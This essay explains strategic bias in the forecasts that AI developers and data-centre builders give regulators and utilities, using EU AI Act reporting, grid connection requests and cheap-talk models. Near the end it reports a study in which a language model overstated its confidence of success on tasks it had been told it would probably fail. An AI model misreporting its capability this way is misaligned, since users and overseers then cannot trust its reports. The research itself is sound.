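# Strategic bias in the forecasts of AI timelines and computing needs that developers and regulators exchange

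## What developers and regulators forecast for each other

Companies that develop advanced AI tell public authorities when they expect their systems to reach a new capability, how much computing power the next training run will take, and how much electricity their data centres will need. Authorities use these forecasts to write rules and plan power grids, and they publish their own forecasts, which the companies read. Both sides have a stake in these forecasts. A company that wants a grid connection quickly may ask for more power than it expects to use, and a company that dislikes a coming rule may forecast a later date for a new capability than it expects. *Strategic bias* is a deliberate gap between what a forecaster believes and what it reports, intended to influence the receiver's decision.

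Direct evidence about AI laboratories is thin. The better figures come from requests for electric power, where somebody eventually reads a meter.

### The parties and what passes between them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their most formal regulatory channel with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The information they send includes *AI timelines*, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated capability or level of risk. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to estimate when they will have a model above the highest "systemic risk tier" that any of their existing models has reached. Developers define these tiers, which are levels of risk tied to required safeguards, so they are forecasting when they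 will cross a threshold they set themselves. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers also choose how much risk counts as acceptable, although they have to fix the criteria beforehand.

Developers also forecast their *compute*, the computing resources needed to train or run AI, which people measure in operations, chips or electric power. EU law measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single piece of arithmetic on a chip. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ FLOPs. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should at least make developers report their hardware stockpiles, capabilities and incidents.

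Forecasts of electricity demand pass through more organisations. An AI developer may build its own data centre or rent one from a specialist builder, and whichever company needs the connection applies to the local utility as a *large load*, the industry's term for a very large electricity customer. The utility adds the request to its own forecast and sends that to a grid operator, such as PJM Interconnection, which covers 13 US states and the District of Columbia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most American grid operators, and ministries such as the US Department of Energy set policy that affects them. The utility and the grid operator can each change the applicant's figure before it enters an official forecast. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents household utility customers, complained that the utilities contributing to PJM's forecast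 used widely varying standards to decide which data-centre projects to include, and that outsiders did not know critical details of even the stricter utilities' thresholds.

Developers also receive forecasts from government bodies. PNNL, a US Department of Energy laboratory, cites projections that data centres will use between 6.7 and 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023. A data centre builder can infer from that range that grid connections will be scarce, and apply for one early.

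### Why an authority has to ask

Only the developer knows its own plans. EU lawmakers gave roughly this reason for early notice in *Recital 112* of the EU AI Act: training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the compute up front, so they can tell before a run is over whether the model will cross the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office prepare before the model reaches the market. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an information deficit between industry and government, and proposes that developers tell governments about upcoming training runs as well as current ones. Some of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so regulators are not alone in seeing the deficit. The paper gives one consequence: early drafts of the AI Act did not address foundation models at all, the large general models that most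 AI products are now built on.

The problem is worse for systems that a company uses only in-house because, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator cannot independently find out which systems exist or what they can do. The regulator may also need facts such as a company's training compute to show that a law covers the company, but be able to demand those facts only once the law applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers often do not disclose the results of their internal evaluations, though it grants that companies have legitimate reasons, such as intellectual property and security, to withhold some information, including training data.

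Authorities need forecasts because what they build takes years. A data-centre builder may want service in one or two years, while a utility may need several for studies, transformers, substations and permits, as Obikwelu wrote in *The New Large-Load Compact*. Waits for a connection exceed five years in many of the large US power markets, according to Mondaq's *From Rejection To National Rulemaking*. Builders plan ahead too. In Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue*, an executive at Flexential, a data-centre company, says it sells facilities two or three years in advance and asks power suppliers for roadmaps five to seven years out. A utility that waits for certainty will build too late, so it has to rely on forecasts, and its other customers may have to pay if those forecasts are wrong.

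Laws also have lead times. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission's power to fine followed in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Models keep advancing in the meantime. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's compute threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models might pass it within months. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had already warned that hundreds might do so within a few years. They also wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. If that is still true, the Office depends heavily on the dates that developers choose to give it.

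### One request, several histories

Suppose a firm asks a utility for 200 megawatts (MW) and four years later draws 100. The *realisation rate*, the share of a forecast or requested quantity that later materialises, is 50 percent. Quite different sequences of events can produce the same rate.

| What the firm believed when it applied | What it filed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It would need 100 MW, and the utility would halve any request | 200 MW at one utility | Strategic bias |
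| It would need 200 MW, on a reasonable reading of the market | 200 MW at one utility | Honest error: the market weakened |
| It would need 200 MW, though its earlier plans had nearly all run high | 200 MW at one utility | Optimism |
| It would need 100 MW, at whichever site got power first | 100 MW at each of two utilities | Hedging |

A line of arithmetic separates the parts:

report − outcome = (report − belief) + (belief − outcome)

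For the firm in the top row, the first bracket is 100 MW and the second is zero. For the firm that misread the market, the first is zero and the second is 100 MW. Only the first bracket can contain strategic bias, but the utility sees only the sum of the two, four years later. Reporting more than the sender believes is usually called *inflation*, and reporting less is called *deflation*. For dates, "earlier" and "later" are clearer.

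Honest errors in this field can be very large. According to the trade news outlet Utility Dive, the equipment maker Schneider's scenarios for AI's power demand in 2030 range from 16.5 to 65.3 gigawatts (GW), a fourfold difference within one company's work.

Optimism bias is a predictable error in what a forecaster believes. Research on large construction projects has long distinguished it from deliberate misstatement. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) lists "strategic misrepresentation" separately from optimism bias and overconfidence. APMG International, a certification body, reports Flyvbjerg's definition of the term as a deliberate and systematic misstatement of costs and benefits to get a project approved. It then confuses the two biases by giving strategic misrepresentation as the reason the UK government tells planners to raise early cost and time estimates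 to allow for optimism bias. A planner can apply one correction for both without knowing which is present, and that may be good enough as long as nobody reacts to the correction. An optimist probably won't react, but a strategist who expects the correction can exaggerate more to offset it.

It is harder to say whether hedging counts as misreporting. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at UC Berkeley, said in August 2026 that data-centre developers routinely file duplicate requests in several utility territories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). Flexential talks to several power providers at once to see which request will succeed first. This is sensible for the firm, and each request describes a data centre that it might really build there, but together the requests overstate demand. Brian Savoy, the chief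 financial officer of the utility Duke Energy, spoke of "double, triple and quadruple counting" in LPPC's *‘Phantom’ data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs*. Hedging becomes misreporting when a developer hides duplicates that the utility asks about, or presents a one-in-two chance of building as a firm plan.

Selection can also bias forecasts, and a regulator can't detect it from any single firm's file. Suppose ten firms' honest estimates of their needs range from 50 to 200 MW around a true average of 100, and only those with estimates above 150 apply. The requests will average more than 150 MW even though no firm lied. Something similar may hold for AI timelines, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to found AI companies and to brief ministers about it. Selection can also affect which forecasters seem accurate. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga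 and Lehmann, 2026) discusses earlier work on the forecaster's dilemma, in which the public checks forecasts only after a disaster, so people who always predict disaster look more accurate than skilled forecasters.

Hoga and Lehmann's own result is stranger, because in it the report departs from the belief with no attempt to sway anyone's decision. They start from a *proper scoring rule*, a payment or penalty that makes reporting one's true probability the best choice for a forecaster who cares only about the score. Then they let the payment arrive as soon as events settle the question. In their example Alice leads a best-of-three series by one game. If the games are even, she wins the series with probability 0.75, which is 0.5 for winning the second game plus 0.25 for losing it and winning the third. Now take a forecaster who values a payment after game two 20 percent more than the same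 payment after game three. Her best report is (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.77. An early win counts for more in her sums, so she leans towards it. (If the event could only be ruled out early, she would lean the other way.)

The same logic applies to forecasts of dates, and Hoga and Lehmann include technological breakthroughs among the events affected. They found strong evidence in tournament data from the forecasting platform Metaculus that forecasters respond to this incentive, and they conclude that existing forecasts probably overstate how likely these events are to happen early. This incentive alone could make an AI timeline too early, even if nobody involved was thinking about regulators.

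### What it takes to show strategic bias

Given all these look-alikes, a charge of strategic bias needs three pieces of evidence:

1. what the sender believed when it reported, for instance from an internal plan, a financing document or testimony;
2. a report that differs from that belief, about the same quantity and the same date;
3. a motive, or a discount that the sender expected, that explains the difference.

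A *discount* is the correction that a receiver applies to a forecast when it suspects bias. The 200 MW firm meets the test for strategic bias if its board papers show a plan for 100 MW, it applies for 200 MW, and an email explains that the utility always cuts requests in half. If the utility does halve the request, it plans for the right amount and the firm has misled nobody. But the same discount harms an honest neighbouring firm, which requests the 100 MW it needs and gets only 50 MW.

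Public evidence seldom meets all three conditions. For power, outsiders can sometimes establish the second, and the motive is rarely hard to guess, but builders do not publish what they privately expect to need. Techstrong IT reported that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates US developers have requested more than 1,066 GW and will get about 28 percent of it. That would leave some 770 GW unserved. However, the estimate is itself a forecast, and the shortfall includes duplicate requests, projects that never found financing, any deliberate inflation, and possibly real demand that utilities cannot meet. Fortune (2025) found no standard practice among utilities for vetting such projects, and quoted a source who said that nobody had looked at the forecast carefully enough to know which parts were speculative, double-counted or real.

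The evidence of strategic bias is weaker for AI timelines. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects dates that AI leaders have given for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and suggests that shifts in those dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. Those motives are plausible, but the dates are public statements, which cannot show that the speakers privately believed something different. An honest forecaster would also change dates in response to new results. Some of the dates have hardly moved. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put a 50 percent chance on AGI by 2028, and in 2025 his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke of 2030. They were answering somewhat different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it fits poorly with the idea that dates shift with funding. The estimates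 that developers file with the AI Office would be better evidence, but EU confidentiality rules cover them, and CSET points out that developers need to publish only summaries, and those only under limited conditions.

Whether a motive is enough to produce a false report depends on what the sender would lose by making one. A forecast is *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it on arrival. Forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive come close to this. Under the Code, the AI Office will understand information about future developments as "subject to change", so a date that slips does not prove bad faith. Power requests are becoming more expensive to make, because utilities have begun to demand larger upfront payments and collateral. In Texas, a utility officer can attest in an *officer letter* that a request without a signed agreement is viable.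 In June 2026, FERC told the regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that by September special tariffs to weed out speculative projects were taking shape across the country, and that the way utilities earn their profits was one of the complications.

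Some of these measures impose a *misreporting cost*, which is the money or credibility a sender loses by reporting something other than its belief. They are imprecise, however. A deposit, for example, burdens an optimistic or hedging firm as much as one that deliberately doubled its figure. If requests drop after a utility introduces a deposit, the drop won't show which kind of firm had filled the queue.

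## How an expected discount changes the forecast

A firm may double its request because the utility halves every request, and the utility may do so because firms ask for double. Economists model this as a game between a *sender*, who knows something, and a *receiver*, who reads the sender's message and makes a decision that affects them both. They look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of habits that neither side would gain by changing on its own. The results are mathematical, and the quantities of power in the examples are invented for illustration.

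### Free talk

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Only the sender knows the true value of some quantity, and the receiver knows that the sender wants a higher decision than the receiver does. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender never reveals the exact value in equilibrium. At most it reveals which of several intervals contains the value. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

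In *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest case. The true value *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a decision *a* and loses (a − t)². The sender loses (a − t − b)², where its bias *b* is the amount by which it wants *a* to exceed *t*. A receiver who learns only that *t* lies in some interval chooses the midpoint.

Exact reports can't stay credible here. If the receiver believed them, a sender with a true value of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6, and the receiver would soon stop believing. Vague reports can stay credible, because exaggerating then changes the receiver's decision by a large amount, often more than the sender wants. With a bias of 0.1 there are two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with decisions of 0.15 and 0.65. A sender whose true value is exactly 0.3 wants a decision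 of 0.4, which is 0.25 from either one, so it has no preference. Senders with lower values prefer the low message and senders with higher values prefer the high one, so no sender gains by lying.

The same condition has to hold at every boundary between intervals, and it makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. *N* intervals together therefore take up N times the length of the lowest one, plus 2N(N − 1)b, and this must add up to 1. The lowest interval has a positive length only if

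2N(N − 1)b < 1

so the largest N that satisfies this is the largest number of messages that the receiver can tell apart. At b = 0.1, two messages give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so two is the limit. At b = 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, which leaves no room for the lower one, and the receiver learns nothing. A small bias of 0.02 allows five messages, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. The lowest message places the true value within a range of 0.04, but the highest leaves a range of 0.36. Free talk from a sender who wants more is least precise about the largest values, and those are the ones a grid planner most needs to know.

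The sender suffers from this too. In the two-message case, the receiver's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing. The sender's average loss is always the receiver's plus b², so here it is 0.041. If the sender could bind itself to tell the truth, it would lose only 0.01. The outcome can also be worse than the two-message case, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to send a meaningful one. Economists usually assume that the parties reach the most informative equilibrium, and Wolitzky describes some formal support for that assumption, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

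Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, recounts Wouter Dessein's earlier result that, in this uniform case, whenever cheap talk can convey any information, the receiver would lose less by letting the sender decide. At b = 0.1 the sender would choose 0.1 too much every time, and the receiver would lose 0.01 instead of 0.031. So a utility that can't verify a mildly biased request might lose less by granting it as filed than by second-guessing it.

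However, cheap talk does not explain why forecasts run high. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, point out that messages are interchangeable if none has a downside for the sender, because only the receiver's interpretation matters. A sender could say "60" or "blue" to mean 50. A rational receiver's decisions are also right on average, so the sender's bias destroys information without fooling anyone. Forecasts will be inflated only if exaggerating has some downside for the sender or some receivers believe what they read.

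### Costly exaggeration

Kartik lists several deterrents to misreporting: audits with penalties, the work of falsifying evidence, and people's dislike of lying. A power applicant's deposit can also deter misreporting if the applicant loses money by asking for too much.

Let *m* be the report and *k* the strength of the misreporting cost. The sender now loses

(a − t − b)² + k(m − t)²

The first term is the forecaster's loss when the decision differs from the one it wants. The second is its loss from exaggerating, which is nearly zero for small exaggerations but large for big ones.

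Suppose the receiver expects inflation and subtracts a discount *D* from every report, so that a = m − D. Write *x* for the sender's inflation, m − t. The sender's loss becomes (x − D − b)² + kx², and the value of x that makes this smallest is

x = (D + b) / (1 + k)

An expected discount therefore directly raises the forecast, but by less than the discount. In equilibrium the receiver's discount must equal the sender's inflation, so D = x. Substituting x for D gives x(1 + k) = x + b, so x = b/k. The sender inflates the forecast by b/k, and the receiver subtracts the same amount.

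Suppose a firm needs 50 GW, with b = 5 and k = 0.5. If the authority at first believed every report, the firm would add 3.3 GW to its forecast. Once the authority learned to subtract 3.3 GW, the firm would add 5.6 GW, and once the authority subtracted 5.6 GW, the firm would add 7.0 GW. The added amount settles at b/k, or 10 GW. The table shows the firm's loss from different reports once the authority subtracts 10 GW from each.

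| Firm reports | Authority plans for | Loss from the decision | Misreporting cost | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 GW | 40 GW | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| 55 GW | 45 GW | 100 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 60 GW | 50 GW | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 65 GW | 55 GW | 0 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

The firm reports 60 GW and the authority plans for 50, which is the firm's true need. The firm is worse off than if the authority had believed an honest report of 50 GW, which would have led to the same decision and a loss of 25 instead of 75. But the firm can't get that result just by reporting honestly, because the authority now responds to a report of 50 GW by planning for 40. Kartik explains that the receiver expects inflated messages, so it takes a true one to mean less than it does. This penalizes any firm that reports honestly, including one that wants no more than the 50 GW it needs.

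Inflation is exactly b/k only when the quantity has no lower or upper limit. Kartik and colleagues solve the case with a floor at zero, where the smallest firm reports the truth and inflation rises towards b/k as the true need grows. With the same b and k, their formula gives inflation of about 5 GW for a firm that needs 2 GW and 9.98 GW for one that needs 50 GW, so the floor hardly matters for large firms.

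A ceiling on reports matters more. Kartik shows that when reports have a maximum, senders near the top can't exaggerate much further, so they all report the maximum. If needs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 GW and nobody can report more than 100, his equations imply that every firm needing more than about 88 GW reports 100. The authority can work out a firm's true need almost perfectly from a lower report, but it can't tell an 89 GW firm from a 99 GW one.

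These models also base the penalty on the gap between the firm's report, m, and its belief, t. Only the firm can see that gap, so a real penalty has to compare the report with the outcome. If the outcome equals the firm's belief plus an unpredictable error that averages zero, the expected penalty is k(m − t)² plus k times the variance of the error. The extra term is the same for every report, so it doesn't change the firm's best report, but it means that an honest firm is penalized too. With a typical error of 10 GW and k = 0.5, an honest firm's average penalty is 50, the same as the strategic firm's penalty for its equilibrium exaggeration in the original model. A penalty strong enough to deter exaggeration may be hard to defend in an industry where honest forecasts miss by a factor of two. The argument also assumes that the firm can't influence the outcome, for instance by running idle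 servers until its consumption matches its forecast.

Credulous readers can lead a sender to inflate its forecast even when lying carries no penalty. Kartik and colleagues consider a sender who addresses a crowd and cares about its average response. A share *q* of the crowd takes the report literally, and the rest infer the truth from it. If the sender wants the average response to exceed the truth by *b*, it inflates the report by *b/q*. Suppose a company needs 50 GW but wants its readers to plan for 55 on average, and a quarter of them are credulous. It announces 70. The credulous readers plan for 70 and the others for 50, so the average is 55. If fewer readers are credulous, the sender can still get the average it wants, but it has to inflate the report more.

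The result changes if the sender faces a single receiver who might be credulous. Inflation is again b/q, but the sender no longer gets what it wants, because a believer would overshoot badly and a sceptic would concede nothing. Kartik and colleagues add that the receiver doesn't need to be credulous, as long as the sender thinks, perhaps wrongly, that it might be. The difference between one receiver and many could matter for AI timelines. A chief executive who names a date in public addresses investors, journalists and officials at once, and some of them will take the date literally. A forecast in a confidential filing has a much smaller audience, and probably a more suspicious one.

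### Firms that differ

The authority's correction worked because it knew b and k, and because these were the same for every firm. Neither condition is likely to hold in practice. Suppose that half the firms always report the truth and the other half are strategic, with b = 5 and k = 0.5 as before. The authority can't tell them apart, so it subtracts the average inflation from every report. If true needs are spread evenly over a wide range, the strategic firms' inflation falls to b/(1 + k − p), where p is the strategic share. Here that is 5 GW, of which the authority subtracts 2.5 GW.

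When a strategic firm and an honest firm each need 50 GW, the strategic firm reports 55 and gets 52.5, while the honest firm reports 50 and gets 47.5. The total is right, so an authority that checks only its total forecast will not notice that it has moved 2.5 GW from each honest firm to a strategic one. The honest firms do some good, because their presence halves the inflation of the others, but they lose capacity as a result. If some of them start to exaggerate, the discount rises and the remaining honest firms lose more.

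Differences in the cost of misreporting cause the same problem. A deposit that a small builder struggles to raise may barely affect a company with plenty of cash, so the company can exaggerate more for the same money. Applying a single discount to everyone then favours the richer company, even if both applicants have the same bias.

In John Morgan and Phillip Stocken's model, which Kartik and colleagues summarise, the sender's bias is either zero or some positive amount, and the receiver doesn't know which. When the possible bias is small, the sender can reveal low values exactly, because a biased sender has no interest in admitting to a low value, but high values are grouped together. A data-centre builder is therefore believable when it says it needs less power than expected, while one that says it needs more could be honest or not.

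An authority could ask senders to disclose their interests. Chung and Harbaugh conclude from experiments that such transparency can improve communication but need not produce unbiased advice. For AI timelines, disclosure might not even show an official whether to move a forecast date earlier or later, because a company may want investors to think that a capability is close and regulators to think that it is distant. The official would also need to know which motive dominated when the company chose its date.

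### Proportional discounts

Planners often find it more natural to multiply a request by a factor than to subtract a fixed amount. If the utility multiplies every request by 0.5, a firm that expects this and needs 100 MW asks for 200 MW and draws 100 MW. The realisation rate is then 50 percent, which seems to confirm the utility's factor. With a factor of 0.25, the firm would have asked for 400 MW and the rate would have been 25 percent. The realisation rate would match any factor the firm expected, including 1, so the match is not evidence that the utility chose the right one.

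Even an honest newcomer's usage can appear to justify the utility's discount. The utility builds for half of what the newcomer needs, and the newcomer draws only that half because the wires can't carry more. The utility's records again show usage at 50 percent of the request, so the honest firm appears to have asked for twice what it needed.

Now suppose that firms want 10 percent more capacity than they need, as a margin, and that the utility resets its factor each round to match the last realisation rate. Each firm still draws 100 MW. As an illustration:

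| Round | Factor applied | Firm requests | Realisation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 220 MW | 45% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 242 MW | 41% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 266 MW | 38% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 293 MW | 34% |

In every round, the firm requests whatever figure will leave it with 110 MW after the discount. Requests grow by 10 percent a round and double in a little over seven rounds, although nobody's need has changed. The utility plans for 110 MW each time, so its corrections achieve nothing. If it used the average of the last two realisation rates, requests would still grow by about 6.5 percent a round. If it announced a fixed factor, requests would jump once and then stay constant, and the utility would still plan for 110 MW.

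Requests can stop growing if misreporting carries a penalty. Suppose the firm minimises the squared gap between its allocation and the 110 MW it wants, plus 0.05 times the square of whatever it requests above 100 MW. Requests then settle at 200 MW and the factor at 0.5. A stable realisation rate of 50 percent could therefore come from firms that exaggerate deliberately until the penalty deters them from going further. It could equally come from firms that want no margin and inflate their requests only to offset a discount that was already in place.

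The illustration is simplified. Real firms don't all know the factor, their needs change between rounds, and a utility would surely notice if requests kept growing while consumption stayed flat. But the illustration shows why a utility shouldn't treat past realisation rates as fixed, like the failure rate of a transformer.

### The ratchet effect and reputation

The senders discussed so far all want a higher decision, but others have reason to want a lower one. If an authority bases next year's target on this year's performance, performing well this year leads to a harder target, so the sender holds back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and Martin Weitzman gave the standard analysis in 1980.

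Suppose a manager earns 1 for each unit produced above target, and each year's target rises by half of the previous year's excess. One extra unit this year earns 1 but raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, and so on. At an interest rate of 10 percent, those higher targets cost the manager 0.83 in today's money, which leaves a sixth of the reward.

Weitzman's problem concerned output, but a forecast can also tighten a target. For example, a sales agent whose forecast of demand helps to set his quota has a reason to forecast low. In the costly-exaggeration formula, such a sender has a negative b. With b = −5 and k = 0.5, it reports 40 GW when it expects 50, and the authority adds 10 to the report. An honest report of 50 would therefore lead the authority to plan for 60. A firm could easily have reasons to forecast both high and low, if a large forecast brings it a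 bigger grid connection but also a bigger bill. When these reasons roughly cancel, the firm will report the truth even if it doesn't value honesty.

Reputation is the other restraint, but it is less reliable than it sounds. In Joel Sobel's 1985 model, as Kartik and colleagues describe it, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender shares its interests or opposes them. An opposed sender tells the truth in the early rounds to build credibility, then uses that credibility to deceive the receiver in the late ones. So a sender with a good record on small, routine forecasts may still lie when the stakes are highest, and the record makes the lie more effective.

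Dishonest senders can also keep misleading the receiver when their own information is imperfect, as in a model by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque that Kartik and colleagues cite. But Wojciech Olszewski found that truth-telling is the only equilibrium if the sender cares enough about looking honest and the receiver has some independent information about what the sender knew. The second condition is demanding, and an authority that learns about AI progress only from developers doesn't meet it.

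*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a sender that reports how confident it is of completing a task and is rewarded whenever the user delegates the task to it. The user doesn't know whether the sender is honest or how capable it is, and sees a result only after delegating. The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in its two-period game. If users assumed that every sender was honest, they would read a failure as an honest mistake, so a sender could bluff without harming its reputation. A sender that cares mainly about the present overstates its confidence. One that thinks further ahead may understate its confidence to earn trust for the next round, but only if users believe that honest senders are a minority.

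Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the sender's place and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. This result shows how one model behaved under an artificial incentive, and is weak evidence of how companies forecast. But a utility is in much the same position as the user in the game, because if it rejects a request outright, it never finds out how much power the firm would have drawn.

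A forecaster may also want to look skilled, which is different from wanting to look honest. Arghal and colleagues credit Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen with showing in 2006 that this desire can get in the way of communication. In a simple example, everyone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that some AI capability will arrive after 2030, but a forecaster has private evidence that it will arrive earlier. Half of all forecasters have evidence that is always right and half have evidence no better than a coin toss, so the evidence is right 75 percent of the time on average. Nobody knows which kind of forecaster they are.

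After weighing the private evidence, the forecaster raises the chance of arrival by 2030 from 20 to 43 percent. "After 2030" is still more likely, so if the audience rewards whoever turns out right, the forecaster says "after 2030" and the audience doesn't learn of the private evidence. The forecast differs from what the evidence suggested even though nobody involved wants to influence policy. The desire for a reputation for being right pulls forecasts towards the consensus, which makes them worse when the consensus is wrong.

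### Predictions that data could test

Several of these mechanisms leave different marks in the records, although honest error or hedging can imitate most of them.

- **Requests respond to the discount.** This is the best test, because optimists probably won't react. In the 50 GW example, each extra gigawatt that the authority subtracts adds about 0.67 GW to the request. With a proportional factor and no misreporting cost, firms should offset the discount completely. Texas planners scale down some requests by a factor, so a change in that factor would be worth watching. The comparison needs the same firms before and after, with no large change in what they need.
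- **Higher costs shrink the exaggeration.** If b/k is right, doubling the misreporting cost should halve the inflation of firms that go on applying. A fall in the total number of requests is much weaker evidence, since hedgers withdraw duplicates too.
- **Realisation rates vary with size.** A fixed 10 GW of inflation gives a rate of 83 percent for a firm that needs 50 GW and 95 percent for one that needs 200. Firms that are offsetting a proportional factor should show roughly the same rate at every size. Under a cap, requests should pile up at the maximum.
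- **Official forecasts are right on average after correction.** Sophisticated receivers undo the inflation they expect, so adjusted forecasts that stay too high for years suggest that some planners believe what applicants tell them. One boom or one recession could produce the same pattern, so the test needs a long record.
- **Forecasts against the sender's interest prove more accurate.** A builder that cuts its own request should come closer to its eventual consumption than one that raises it, and planners should discount it less.
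- **The future restrains the sender.** Firms that expect to apply again should exaggerate less than firms making a single application, and their accuracy should get worse as the relationship nears its end. Where past use or past forecasts set the next obligation, reports should run low.

The power sector can supply data for most of these tests. There is much less usable data on AI timelines, because many of the forecast dates are still in the future and an outsider rarely knows what discount, if any, an official applied to the forecasts.

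## What each party gains from a high or a low forecast

In the models above, a single number, b, measured how far a sender wants a decision to exceed the truth. A real company has a different b for each decision that a forecast affects. The table shows what each party stands to gain.

| Party | Early timeline | Late timeline | High compute forecast | Low compute forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
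| Frontier developer | Attracts capital; supports requests for state help | Postpones safeguards | Reserves scarce power and chips | Avoids duties tied to training compute |
| Data-centre builder | Attracts tenants and lenders | Little | Holds places in several queues | Cuts minimum bills and capacity obligations |
| Chip seller | Brings orders forward | Weakens the case for export controls | Makes customers fear a shortage and order early | Answers complaints that exports starve domestic buyers |
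| Utility | Adds urgency to its building plans | Little | Justifies assets that earn a return | Spares it from defending idle plants |
| Grid operator | Little | Little | Guards against blame for blackouts | Guards against blame for high bills |
| AI regulator | Supports a bigger budget and urgent rules | Excuses slow preparation | Justifies wider coverage | Keeps its caseload manageable |
| Elected government | Justifies subsidies or emergency measures | Puts off unpopular choices | Promises investment | Calms voters about electricity bills |

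The motives behind power forecasts come from public tariffs, contracts and utility regulation. Most of the motives behind timeline forecasts, and all of those in the chip seller's row, are inferred from how a forecast would benefit the party making it. Neither kind of motive proves that anyone acted on it.

### A cheap request and a costly contract

A builder's motive changes when it signs a contract. Before that, requesting power usually costs little. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a study commissioned by an environmental group, quotes a former Texas utility commissioner as saying that builders will keep buying places in the queue as long as a place costs less than the chance of using it is worth. Suppose early power at a site would be worth $50 million to a builder, which has a one in ten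 chance of choosing that site. The place in the queue is then worth $5 million, so the builder will apply if the fee is lower than that, and will do the same at any other site where the fee is less than the place is worth. Utilities increasingly give these early requests less weight in their forecasts.

The builder signs a contract later, after the utility has told it what the connection will cost and when it will be ready. Many contracts set a minimum bill, so the customer pays for a fixed share of its contracted capacity even if it uses less. London Economics International found minimums from 50 to 85 percent. According to LPPC, the utility AEP Ohio charges for 85 percent of a data centre's stated needs. At that level, a firm that needs 100 MW can contract for about 117 MW without paying extra because of the minimum. At 50 percent it can contract for 200 MW, so the weakest of these minimums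 would not deter a firm from doubling its stated needs.

Other terms are stricter. Customers of Indiana Michigan Power need the state commission's approval to reduce their contracted capacity, according to *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* by RMI, an energy research non-profit. A builder facing such terms could request 200 MW in spring and sign for 110 MW in autumn even if its needs had not changed.

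A builder can even gain by reporting too little demand. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (2026) analyses a rule under which data centres must arrange generating capacity to cover their "firm" demand, the part they can't switch off in a shortage. For every megawatt of firm demand it hides, a data centre saves the price of that capacity but pays a penalty if a shortage occurs. Hiding demand is unprofitable only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of a shortage is at least as large as the saving. With a hypothetical saving of $10,000 per megawatt each month and a 2 percent monthly chance of a shortage, the penalty would have to be at least $500,000 per megawatt. A stricter capacity requirement increases the incentive to hide demand unless the penalty rises too. The paper notes that reputation, verification and a data centre's own need for a reliable grid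 also encourage honesty, but its model leaves them out.

A large customer may also want lower official forecasts for reasons other than its own bill. London Economics International reports that Microsoft urged Georgia's regulators to rely mainly on mature projects with firm commitments, because an overly high forecast could lead to too much carbon-intensive generation.

### What utilities earn on what they build

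Utilities could challenge inflated requests, but they have little financial reason to. An investor-owned US utility usually recovers its costs from customers, plus a return on its *rate base*, which is the plants, lines and other capital it owns. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) gives the example of a utility with $10 billion of capital and an allowed return of 8 percent, which collects $800 million a year to pay its lenders and shareholders.

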